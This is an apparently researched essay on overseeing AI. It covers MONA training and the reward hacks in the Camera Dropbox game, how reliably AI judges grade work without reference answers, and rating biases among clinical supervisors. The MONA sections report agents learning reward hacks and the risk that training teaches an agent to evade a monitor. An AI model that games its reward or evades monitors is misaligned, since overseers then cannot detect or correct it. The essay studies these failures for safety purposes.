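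A developer would have trouble finding the safe range of horizons outside a toy game. When the experimenters made the camera harder to block, so that the hack took more moves, longer horizons became safe. Outside the game, nobody knows how long the shortest hack is, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative guess. Poor approval can be worse than none. The experimenters compared no approval with approval whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for finishing the task. Agents without approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task but were better at avoiding the hack.

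These results are better evidence about noise than about a bias like the manager's against actions that take skill to follow up. A small bias of that kind in the overseer could mislead a one-step agent more reliably than large random errors could.

The experiment also gave the overseer a policy already known to be good and an exact calculation of how well it would do, which real overseers lack. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing these with approval that a program learns from examples. One simple classifier estimated how likely each move was to belong to intended play, another estimated how likely it was to belong to a hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second.

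| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from data that the MONA team released, so they are not an independent replication. Only the last row is new, and its 0% is weak evidence of safety. The agent neither hacked nor did the task in the remaining 88% of games, and an agent that can't reliably push one box into a hole is unlikely to manage the longer sequence the hack requires. Its training run was about 650 times shorter than those in the other rows. With more training, it might have learned the task, the hack, or both. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary agent after the same 1,536 steps. Heath also ran most settings only once.

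Learning approval in this way is also difficult because the classifier for hacks needs examples that someone has already labelled as hacks. MONA is meant for overseers who can't recognise hacks, so labelling the examples requires some of the ability these overseers lack.

### Why not let the overseer choose?

MONA's use of approval resembles the approval-directed agent, an older proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent called Arthur, who takes the actions that his overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly. An action has to look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when other moves are better.

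If Hugh's judgement sets the limit, why doesn't he make the decisions himself? Part of the reason is effort. In Arbital's description, Arthur acts on an estimate of the rating Hugh would give, without Hugh actually rating each action. Under MONA, overseers do give ratings during training, but they can spend far more time on each than a working agent would have. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a single rating could draw on an entire research project.

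People can also often recognise a good action that they would not have thought of. The paper proves a version of this. If approval equals the true value of letting an expert carry on, and training works perfectly, then the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert on the measured reward from every situation. It can do better by choosing an action that the expert would not have taken but could have followed up well. This fails when the agent cannot carry out the follow-up its score is based on, as with the driver who falls off the narrow road.

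The coding experiment also provides some support. Gemini 1.5 Flash served as both the agent and the scorer of the tests, and the MONA agent still improved steadily. However, the experimenters had instructed the agent to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and the reward for the program itself came from running the tests, not from the scorer's opinion. A cleaner experiment would have the overseer take every action itself and compare the results.

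### Is short-sighted training worth it?

Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, as a critic who questions the value of myopic optimisation. The case against it starts with the overseer's task, which is harder because under ordinary training she can wait to see whether a plan works, while under MONA she has to predict whether it will. To judge the first step of a ten-step plan well, she must imagine the other nine. If she imagines them in enough detail to recognise a clever plan, she may also imagine the misleading parts and fall for them. If she imagines them too vaguely to be misled, she may also fail to reward clever plans.

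There is also a mathematical objection. Take any approval function M(s, a), let s′ be the situation that follows action a, and define an ordinary reward as

R = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is again the discount factor. M then satisfies the equation that defines the best possible action values for R. An agent that plans far ahead to maximise R will therefore prefer the same actions as a one-step agent that maximises M. So short-sighted training can't be safe merely because it is short-sighted, and everything depends on what went into M.

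The experiments partly support this. The loan agent trained on grounded approval still hacked, even though it was just as short-sighted as the other MONA agents. But the main experiments used the same scores for MONA and ordinary training, and only the ordinary agents hacked. The conversion formula doesn't contradict that result, because it changes the rewards to cancel out the longer horizon, and the ordinary agents' rewards weren't changed in this way. Both the horizon and the source of the scores therefore affected whether agents hacked.

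Farquhar and colleagues give a more limited answer to the worry about manipulation. They argue that an agent has no reason to learn a strategy that the overseer cannot follow, because it earns no extra approval and probably takes extra effort to carry out. For example, an agent that sends out harmful code would not learn to compress it to get past a scanner, since compression would not make the action look more useful to the overseer. This argument does not rule out single-step hacks in which the overseer imagines a plan correctly but wrongly likes it.

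Overseers will also fail to foresee some good moves. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to reach with MONA, since even top players would not have approved of it at the time. They point out that the rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange strategy that wins is a good one. Where the reward may be flawed, a strange strategy that scores well might be a discovery or an exploit of the flaw, and people may be unable to tell which. Letting the agent explain its move before the overseer rates it might get some surprising good moves approved, but it also rewards persuasive explanations.

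In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of the time with MONA, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could still spot and correct most reward hacking. They made an exception for safety properties where a developer cannot accept even rare hidden failures and does not trust the monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against such a monitor can teach the agent to evade it, which they compared to breeding resistant bacteria by using a weak antibiotic.

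## Can an AI judge grade an answer it could not have written?

The web shop's manager marked the expert's diagnosis wrong because it differed from her own. An AI judge with no answer key risks the same mistake on any problem it can't solve, although it may still recognise a correct answer it couldn't have found.

Experiments on this usually report Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

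κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the manager and a panel of experts each accept 80 of the same 100 bug reports. If the manager had picked her 80 at random, she and the panel would agree on about 68 reports, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they agree on 84, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

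### Questions the judge got wrong

For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations. Six language models each answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. The researchers collected three human verdicts on each response and dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

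Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each graded the responses with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. The researchers also knew which questions each judge had answered correctly itself. The table gives κ values from the paper's April 2026 revision for three of the judges when grading one response at a time.

| Judge | Its own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
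|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

When GPT-4o had answered a question wrongly, its verdicts without a reference answer were barely better than chance, given a margin of error of 0.14. Using its own wrong answer as the reference didn't help. With a human-written reference, κ rose to 0.81. The other judges improved in the same way, so they could often recognise a match with a correct answer that they had failed to produce.

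Good reference answers also made up for a weak judge. Across all questions, Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest judge, reached a κ of 0.63 with human references. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, reached 0.47 with no reference and 0.52 with its own answers as references.

κ depends on how many of the responses are right, which differs between the two groups of questions, so the 0.81 doesn't mean that GPT-4o grades best on questions it can't answer. On F1, another measure of accuracy, GPT-4o with human references scored about the same on both groups (0.86 and 0.84).

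The experiment may also overstate how much the human references help, because the human graders saw them too and were told to treat them as correct. If a reference contained a mistake or overlooked a valid alternative, the graders and the AI judge could make the same error and count as agreeing. The professionals chose questions with unambiguous answers, which reduces this problem.

### What the average hides

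Without a reference, GPT-4o was close to guessing on the hard questions, but its overall κ of 0.47 doesn't show this. The overall κ is even slightly higher than the 0.46 for the questions it could answer.

This can happen because knowing which questions are easy is enough to raise a judge's agreement with the experts. Suppose the experts accept 90 of 100 answers to easy questions and 20 of 100 answers to hard ones. The judge accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one. It can't tell good answers from bad ones within either group, so κ is 0 in both. But over all 200 answers it agrees with the experts 170 times, and κ is 0.70.

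The average also depends on the mix of questions. GPT-4o answered about 70% of these questions correctly, so the ones it got wrong had limited weight in the average. In an easier test, they would have almost none. A developer who checks a judge on easy questions therefore learns little about how well it grades hard ones.

Without an answer key, judges also tend to be too lenient. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers. Adding a reference answer reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and human verdicts on a subset generally supported the changes. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models similarly gave numerical ratings that bunched near the top of the scale, because most responses look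 strong when a judge sees them alone.

In training, this leniency would reward an agent for plausible wrong answers. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample that has reference answers before trusting it on work that has none.

### Should the judge answer first?

Using its own answers as the answer key barely helped GPT-4o grade questions it couldn't answer. Yet Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, recommend this method when no better reference is available. They tested 11 judges on answers from three mostly weaker models. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, judges graded better with this method than with ordinary judging if they could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. They expect the threshold to differ on other tests.

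Their results suggest why showing a judge its own answer helps. Judges often failed to use what they knew. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3, both strong models, had an F1 score of only about 60% when they judged wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly. All 11 judges accepted too many answers, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. A judge that sees its own answer is less likely to overlook how the answer it is judging differs.

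Answering the question before grading a response helps a judge only if it can solve enough of the questions. Assume that comparing the response with the judge's own answer gives the right verdict whenever the judge's answer is right. When the judge's answer is wrong, the verdict is still right if the response is wrong in a different way, which we assume happens in 30% of these cases. The verdict is wrong if the response is correct or shares the judge's mistake. A judge that solves 80% of the questions then gives the right verdict 86% of the time, and one that solves 40% does so 58% of the time. If both would be right 70% of the time without answering first, then answering first helps the stronger judge and hurts the weaker one. To break even, a judge would have to solve about 57% of the questions.

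Krumdick and colleagues' data fit this account, most clearly in a second task where the judge had to pick the correct response from two. On questions GPT-4o could answer, using its own answer raised κ from 0.78 to 0.86. On questions it couldn't answer, κ fell from 0.30 to 0.16, though the margins of error are wide. Its F1 score over all questions rose from 0.82 to 0.86. A developer who looked only at that overall score would adopt the method and might make grading worse on the questions the judge can't answer.

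One finding by Lin and colleagues seems to contradict *No Free Labels*. After controlling for whether the response was right, they found only a weak link between a judge's ability to answer a question and its ability to judge other models' answers to it. Easier questions may explain part of the gap between the "right" and "wrong" rows in the table above, because other models usually answer them correctly and a generous judge does well on them. But easier questions can't explain the gap between columns, where the same judge grades the same responses with a different key. Lin and colleagues also found that the link became much stronger when judges used their own answers as references, as one would expect if a judge can then grade only about as well as it can answer.

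### How good does the reference have to be?

A model can write the reference answer, but a person has to check it. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, combining the results from all five judges.

| Reference | κ |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, which people had checked | 0.61 |
| The reference for a different question | 0.50 |
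| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, then edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The checked model answers did almost as well as the human ones. Since checking an answer is usually quicker than writing one, this could save much expert time. But some model has to produce a correct answer first, which is least likely on the hardest questions. Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges favour their own responses more when the reference is also their own answer.

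The wrong references did more harm than an irrelevant one. A judge that faithfully follows a wrong reference rejects correct answers, so the low figure is mostly due to the references. Such references are used in practice. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 references that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

Even a correct reference can mislead a judge when a task has many good answers. The key "two database jobs keep blocking each other" works for marking a diagnosis. A key for the repair is harder to write, because the expert could reschedule one of the jobs or rewrite it, and either might work. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found this problem with summaries of news articles. Showing the judge the original article made its complaints more precise, but adding a correct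 reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

For open-ended work, the judge may need the source material more than a model answer. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information. A judge given only this reply found no fault in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it identified a price range in one of them. Even a better judge would have missed the error without the passages, because nothing in the reply showed that it was wrong. In a larger test of whether claims matched their sources, the best judge without the source scored 0.587 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while the worst judge with the source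 scored 0.775. The most expensive of these judges cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

### When the judge doesn't believe the key

A reference helps only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do so by replacing correct reference answers with false ones. They told the judge to grade by the reference, so it should have accepted responses that matched the false answer and rejected those that gave the true one. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on SciQ, a science question set, when the false reference was a randomly chosen answer of the same general type.

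| Judge | True reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

A judge that rejected every response would score 50% here. Judges most often failed by rejecting a response even though it matched the reference they were given. False references that sounded plausible caused smaller losses.

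For GPT-4o, firmer instructions reduced the loss on random references from 48.7 points to 34.1. Step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2, apparently because it gave the model more chances to rely on its own beliefs. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't fix the problem, and larger models in the same family were sometimes worse. But GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset, and the Qwen model trained to reason lost far less than its ordinary version. The problem may therefore be much smaller in the strongest judges of late 2026.

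How much this matters depends on why the judge and the key disagree. A reference is meant to correct a judge that is wrong, and the evidence for that case is more encouraging. Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and had it grade responses to them, first with the true answer as the reference and then with its own. Its accuracy was nearly the same both times. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had also found that models could judge accurately with a reference after answering the question wrongly, as GPT-4o did in *No Free Labels*. A model that gets a hard question wrong is often unsure of its answer, and may drop it when shown a better one.

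The greater danger is a false belief that the judge holds firmly. Judges ignored false reference answers more often on questions about facts that never change than on questions about facts that change quickly. So a judge might reject a correct reference answer if a fact that had been stable for decades changed after the judge was trained.

A judge shouldn't always follow the answer key, since one that did would have repeated the errors in MT-Bench's references. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges identify a wrong reference and overrule it. A sensible arrangement would have the judge report any disagreement with the key for a person to review. This takes little expert time if disagreements are rare, and it finds both wrong keys and judges that reject correct ones.

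### More judges instead of a key

Running several AI judges is cheaper than hiring an expert, but combining their verdicts helps little when they make the same mistakes, as AI judges tend to. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models never beat the best single judge, and on one dataset it trailed by 12.8 points. The comparison slightly favours the single judge because the experimenters picked it after seeing the results. On health questions that another judge had got wrong, the three models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) estimates the effective size of a panel of 32 AI judges at 4.2 to 6.5.

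Studies from November 2026 still find that the answer key matters more than the choice of judge. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers to numerical questions about solar cells. With the key, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, agreed with the true verdicts 88.4% of the time (κ = 0.673). It still accepted 10.3% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.6% of the correct ones. These rates imply that about a fifth of the answers were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed about 80% of the time (κ = 0). Without the key, neither this model nor a smaller one could reliably tell correct answers from wrong ones.

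*GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, uses both remedies. Three judges from different developers each receive the reference solution, and the final mark is the median of their marks. Every case also has three control answers: the reference solution itself, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that merely repeats the facts. A judge that gave a high mark to the solution for the wrong case would be rewarding legal style and ignoring the law.

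### How many expert labels can a judge save?

A developer could also accept that a judge is biased, measure the bias, and correct for it. The judge grades thousands of a model's answers, and experts grade a few hundred answers that the judge has also graded. The estimate is then

estimated accuracy = judge's average + average of (expert's score − judge's score)

where the second average covers only the answers that the experts graded. If the judge accepts 82% of all answers, and the experts' acceptance rate on their sample is 8 points higher than the judge's, the estimate is 90%. Unlike the judge's own figure, this one is right on average. But the correction comes from a small sample, so it is uncertain, and only more expert labels can make it precise.

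Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how many expert labels this approach can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores, where each score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the developer weights the judge's scores and the expert labels optimally, it needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many expert labels as it would without the judge. They proved that no other unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better.

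They then proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, using the judge saves at most half the expert labels, however many answers it grades.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge grades all 1,000 but gets 100 verdicts wrong. Measuring the model's accuracy means counting its failures, and the judge makes as many errors as the model does. Even if the judge catches all 100 failures, its 100 errors must all be rejections of correct answers, so half of its 200 rejections are false alarms. How much the judge saves depends on which errors it makes.

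| Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted | ρ² | Expert labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.44 | About 560 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.20 | About 800 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.07 | About 930 |

Judges without an answer key tend to accept too much, so the last row may be closer to practice than the first. All three judges are "90% accurate", so we can learn little about a judge from that figure alone. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice questions and MT-Bench, the possible saving was usually below half, and exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

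Using a judge without any correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and uses its own answers as the key. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets them right and 15 more. The judge marks these additional correct answers wrong because they differ from its own, so A scores 95 and B scores 85.

The limit is less strict when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the theoretical maximum saving in labels rises to three quarters. A checked reference answer can give a judge this kind of advantage. Producing one also takes expert time, but the financial professionals' answers can be used to grade any number of models, whereas a verdict on one model's response is often no use for the next. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's rates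 of correct and false acceptance into the estimate. Knowing those rates reliably could reduce the need for new labels, but they normally have to be measured on answers that experts have already graded.

### Can a model learn more than its judge knows?

Dorner and colleagues' theorem is about measuring a model and doesn't rule out training one on a weaker judge's verdicts. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, and GPT-4 did better than that model. On language tasks it came close to GPT-3.5's level when the training also encouraged it to keep its own confident answers where they conflicted with the labels. The gains were much smaller when it had to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer, which is close to what an AI judge does.

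Work from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons for caution about relying on a strong model to outperform the weaker judge that trains it. A strong model can disregard scattered mistakes in its labels more easily than a regular pattern of mistakes, because it can learn the pattern. Krumdick and colleagues found that a judge's errors are concentrated on the questions it can't answer, and Kranti and Vajjala found that judges more often accept wrong answers than reject right ones. Burns and colleagues also had the correct answers, so they could tell that GPT-4 had outperformed the weaker model that supervised it. A developer without those answers would have to pay experts to check whether its own model had done the same, and using a judge weaker than the model could save at most about half of that cost.

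## What do clinical supervisors compare their trainees with?

An AI judge without an answer key tends to compare a response with its own answer. Senior doctors also have no answer key for most of what they see a junior doctor do, since two good doctors may interview the same patient quite differently. But senior doctors are usually better at the job than their trainees, so research on them shows how even a competent overseer's standard can go wrong.

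Most of this research uses one of two settings. One is the mini-clinical evaluation exercise (mini-CEX), in which a supervisor watches a trainee with a patient and then rates skills such as interviewing, physical examination and counselling. The American form has a nine-point scale, on which 1–3 is unsatisfactory, 4–6 satisfactory and 7–9 superior. A British form has six points, from well below to well above what the examiner expects of a doctor finishing the first year of practice. This form names the standard, but the examiner has to remember what such a doctor can do.

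In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students do a series of short tasks called stations. The examiner at each station watches one student after another do the same task and marks them all with the same scheme. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* (Chong, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) dates the format to 1975 and explains that its uniform tasks and checklists were meant to minimise examiner bias. Yet one study in the review attributed as much as 45% of the variation in scores to how strict or lenient the examiners were.

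### Better doctors mark harder

Kogan, Conforti and colleagues suspected that doctors with better clinical skills would be stricter raters. In their study, *What drives faculty ratings of residents' clinical skills?* (2010), 44 doctors who taught internal medicine each saw eight standardised patients, people trained to present the same case every time, so that the researchers could score the doctors' own skills. The doctors then used the mini-CEX to rate four scripted videos in which volunteers played residents (American doctors in specialist training).

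| Doctor's own skill | What the doctor rated in residents | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | Interviewing | −0.55 |
| Taking a history | Organisation | −0.35 |
| Conducting the visit | Interviewing | −0.41 |
| Conducting the visit | Physical examination | −0.42 |
| Conducting the visit | Organisation | −0.36 |

The minus signs mean that more skilled doctors gave lower ratings. Squaring the first correlation gives 0.30, so the doctors' skill at taking a history could account for about 30% of the variation in their ratings of interviewing. Their experience and other background characteristics were unrelated to their ratings.

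The sizes of these correlations are uncertain because the study included only 44 doctors. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to −0.73 for the strongest and from −0.06 to −0.59 for the weakest. The researchers also had many pairs of skills and ratings to compare, and correlations that stand out among many in a small sample tend to be overestimates. The conference version, with 43 doctors, gave similar figures after controlling for teaching experience, but it appears to be an earlier analysis of the same study, not a replication.

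A correlation also doesn't explain why skilled doctors were stricter. They may notice omissions that others miss, or expect residents to do what they do themselves. Some doctors may also care more about interviewing, which would make them both better at it and stricter. A stricter rating isn't necessarily more accurate, since the skilled doctors may have been too harsh, the others too lenient, or both.

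If doctors do compare trainees with their own practice, a weak supervisor will tend to be generous. The web shop's manager made the opposite error when she imagined using the expert's recording tool and gave it a 3. Good work looks better to a weak overseer when she compares it with her own, but worse when she imagines having to finish it and lacks the skill. So we can't predict which way she will err without knowing how she uses her own ability when she judges the work.

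### "I would never do that"

The researchers also interviewed the doctors about their ratings. *Opening the black box of clinical skills assessment via observation* (Kogan, Conforti and colleagues, 2011) reports that the doctors used several standards and often switched between them, even while rating a single encounter.

Many supervisors compared the resident with themselves, and they did so more often than the researchers had expected. After watching a resident open a conversation by announcing bad news, one said, "I would never do that." Another wondered whether it was fair to expect a junior doctor to ask a question that she herself only hoped she would ask. Some remembered their own performance as residents, or asked how they would want a doctor to treat them.

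Many also compared the resident with others at the same stage. One said she would have rated the same performance slightly lower if the resident had been a year further into training. Others weren't sure that the year of training should matter. Some compared the resident with practising doctors, and because they knew some with poor skills, they questioned how much they could reasonably demand of a resident. Only a few judged by what the patient needed, such as a correct diagnosis. The doctors rarely used published frameworks for good practice, and several described a gut feeling.

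Raters can give the same work different marks depending on which of these standards they use. A resident may be ahead of others in her year, behind her supervisor and not yet safe to see patients alone. One rater could therefore give her a 7 and another a 4 even if they agree about everything she did.

The doctors also interpreted the same behavior differently. In one video, a resident stood with his arms folded while telling a patient that she had cancer. One doctor concluded that he wanted to get it over with, and another that he hadn't had much practice. Kogan and colleagues found that doctors seldom checked such guesses, even in the two live encounters, where they could have asked the resident.

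Turning a judgement into a number added more variation. Some doctors averaged the separate skills, while others refused to let kindness make up for incompetence. One said she could distinguish about four levels, not nine. Another gave nearly everyone in the satisfactory range a 6 to avoid having to defend a 4 or a 5. This doctor's scores would look lenient even if her private standard were strict.

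All the doctors worked in general internal medicine in one region of the United States, so the mix of yardsticks may differ elsewhere. Interviews also reveal only the yardsticks that people know they use.

### Three good videos or three poor ones

The manager who spent a morning reading interns' reports gave the expert's note a 9 instead of a 7. In 2011, Peter Yeates, Kevin Eva and colleagues tested whether doctors make the same error. UBC's *Examiners tend to grade relative to work already seen* (2012) describes the videos they used, in which first-year doctors followed scripts for good, borderline and poor performances.

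The examiners were 41 senior doctors from England and Wales who had experience with the mini-CEX. The researchers randomly assigned 20 to watch and score three good performances, and the other 21 to watch and score three poor ones. Then everyone scored the same three borderline performances on the six-point scale, where 3 means borderline.

| Scores for the borderline videos | After three good videos | After three poor videos |
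|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Fail | 33 of 60 (55%) | 15 of 63 (24%) |
| In between | 22 of 60 (37%) | 23 of 63 (37%) |
| Pass | 5 of 60 (8%) | 25 of 63 (40%) |

The means differed by 0.67 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 1.07. A trainee with a borderline performance was almost five times as likely to pass if the examiner had first watched weak colleagues rather than strong ones. The 123 scores came from only 41 examiners, so they carry less information than 123 independent scores would. But the researchers assigned the examiners at random and showed them the same borderline videos, so the earlier videos are by far the most likely cause of the difference.

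Examiners also differ in general strictness, which worries medical schools because students can't choose their examiners. In this experiment, the earlier videos mattered more. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) attributes 24% of the variation in scores to the contrast effect and 18% to examiners' consistent strictness or leniency. Those shares depend on the design, which made the contrast large by using very unequal performances.

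### Confident and unaware

The first experiment had no group that saw the borderline videos without watching others first, so it couldn't show whether the good videos lowered scores, the poor ones raised them, or both. *Relatively speaking* (Yeates, Cardell and colleagues, 2015) included this comparison in a later experiment, in which 61 clinicians watched good, borderline and poor performances in different orders. Seeing a single earlier video was enough to change the scores they gave.

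| Performance | Seen first | Seen after a contrasting video |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 4.36 | 5.01 (after a poor one) |
| Borderline | 3.55 | 2.96 (after a good one) |

So the effect can work in both directions, although the score for the poor performance did not shift significantly. Across the series, each score seemed to depend on an average of what the examiner had recently seen.

Examiners who saw a borderline performance first gave it an average score of 3.55, well above the 3 that its label suggests. The average was almost exactly 3 when examiners had seen a good performance beforehand. Examiners may therefore start out lenient, in which case a strong example could correct them rather than mislead them. However, 3 may not be the correct mark, because the researchers wrote the scripts and examiners might reasonably disagree with them.

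The examiners didn't seem to know that the order of the performances was affecting their scores. In *'You're certainly relatively competent'* (Yeates, O'Neill and colleagues, 2013), one group of senior doctors watched a set of videos from best to worst and another watched it from worst to best. The first group gave an average score of 2.97 and the second 3.50. The doctors' ratings of their confidence in each score were unrelated to how much the order affected them, so a medical school couldn't find the distorted scores by looking for hesitant examiners.

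The researchers had also asked the doctors to estimate what percentage of other first-year doctors would do better on the same task. They hoped that thinking about typical performance would make the doctors less dependent on recent examples. But a few minutes of video had also changed the doctors' idea of what a typical first-year doctor can do. Those who started with the best videos thought that 57% of first-year doctors would do better, and those who started with the worst thought 43%.

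### Does it happen in real exams?

Scripted good and poor performances differ more than most real students do. *Are Examiners' Judgments in OSCE-Style Assessments Influenced by Contrast Effects?* (Yeates, Moreau and Eva, 2015) therefore examined real scores from a 2011 British clinical assessment and 2008 admission interviews at the University of Alberta. Candidates tended to score lower when those just before them had scored higher. The link was stronger with the average of the last three candidates than with the last one alone. It persisted after examiners had judged several people, and explained up to 11% of the variation in scores.

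The researchers didn't control the order of candidates, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments give. However, differences in examiners' strictness, an obvious alternative explanation, would produce the opposite pattern. A strict examiner gives everyone low marks, which would make neighbouring scores similar.

The 2022 study by Yeates and colleagues found no contrast effect in a real exam that had some of the control of an experiment. At Keele University in England, 113 third-year medical students took an OSCE with 12 stations, each marked from 6 to 27. Some examiners also scored videos of students on a tablet between live candidates. Different examiners saw the same video after different candidates, so the researchers could compare the scores it received after stronger and weaker candidates.

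A contrast effect would have lowered the scores given after strong students. Instead, scores averaged 19.5 after stronger students and 18.9 after weaker ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the reported statistics, the true contrast effect could still be as large as about 0.8 points. An effect as large as in the earlier experiments, relative to the spread of scores, would have been about 2.2 points, so this study is good evidence against an effect of that size in this exam. The analysis of all the scores, live and video, also found no contrast effect.

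Yeates and colleagues offer several explanations:

- The students may have been too similar. Those before a video averaged only 11–13% of the scale above or below it. The weaker groups were below the pass mark in just 36% of cases, and the stronger groups reached the level for a good performance in just 30%.
- The examiners had an easier job. In the mini-CEX, they must work out what is wrong with the patient while judging the trainee, and with real patients they must also keep the patient safe. In this OSCE, they knew the diagnosis and had prompts for each task.
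- The examiners may have had a clearer idea of what third-year students can do, and they had scored and discussed practice videos some months earlier.

Similarity is the simplest of these explanations, because it also fits the weaker effects in the earlier field data. The researchers point out a problem with the other two. If clear prompts and a shared idea of the level had steadied the examiners, they should have agreed with one another, but their average scores for the videos, adjusted for which videos they saw, ranged from 13.2 to 26.1.

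The study did find some calibration drift. Examiners gave the same videos an average of 19.9 when they saw them early in the session and 18.6 when they saw them late. Almost a quarter of all performances in the exam were close enough to the pass mark for this 1.3-point difference to change the result. But the drift was not clear in the analysis of all scores, and other OSCE studies have found examiners becoming more lenient over time. An exam board therefore couldn't safely correct for it with a standard adjustment.

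### Hearing about a trainee beforehand

Supervisors often know something about a trainee before they watch her. In what medical educators call learner handover, one supervisor passes on information about a trainee to the next. The new supervisor can then focus on the trainee's weaknesses, but may also see what the last supervisor's description led them to expect.

Shaw, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *How Biased Are You?*, divided 42 doctors at the University of Ottawa into three groups, which received a positive handover, a negative one or none. All of them rated the same six videos on the nine-point mini-CEX. The average rating was 5.97 after a positive handover and 5.29 after a negative one. Of the 28 doctors who received a handover, 14 believed that it had not influenced them. Twenty-two of the 28 worked out what the study was about, so knowing about the risk of bias was evidently not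 enough to prevent it.

Even a single word can have this effect. In *The Power of One Word to Paint a Halo or a Horn* (2023), attendees at a medical education conference heard that a learner was "above-average" or "below-average" before watching a video. The learner's score averaged 15.1 out of 30 with the first label and 12.5 with the second.

These scores moved towards the earlier information, which psychologists call assimilation, whereas scores in the contrast experiments moved away from it. The difference seems to depend partly on how raters got the information. Although there are exceptions, they tend to assimilate what they hear about someone and to contrast what they have watched themselves. A doctor looks better to raters who have just watched a video of a weak doctor, but worse to raters who have been told that she is weak herself.

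Assimilation is sometimes reasonable. One consultation is a small sample of a resident's work, so a supervisor judging the resident's general ability should take earlier evidence into account. But a mini-CEX rating is meant to cover the consultation the supervisor has just watched. If the handover affects that rating, anyone who later reads the file will count the first supervisor's opinion twice.

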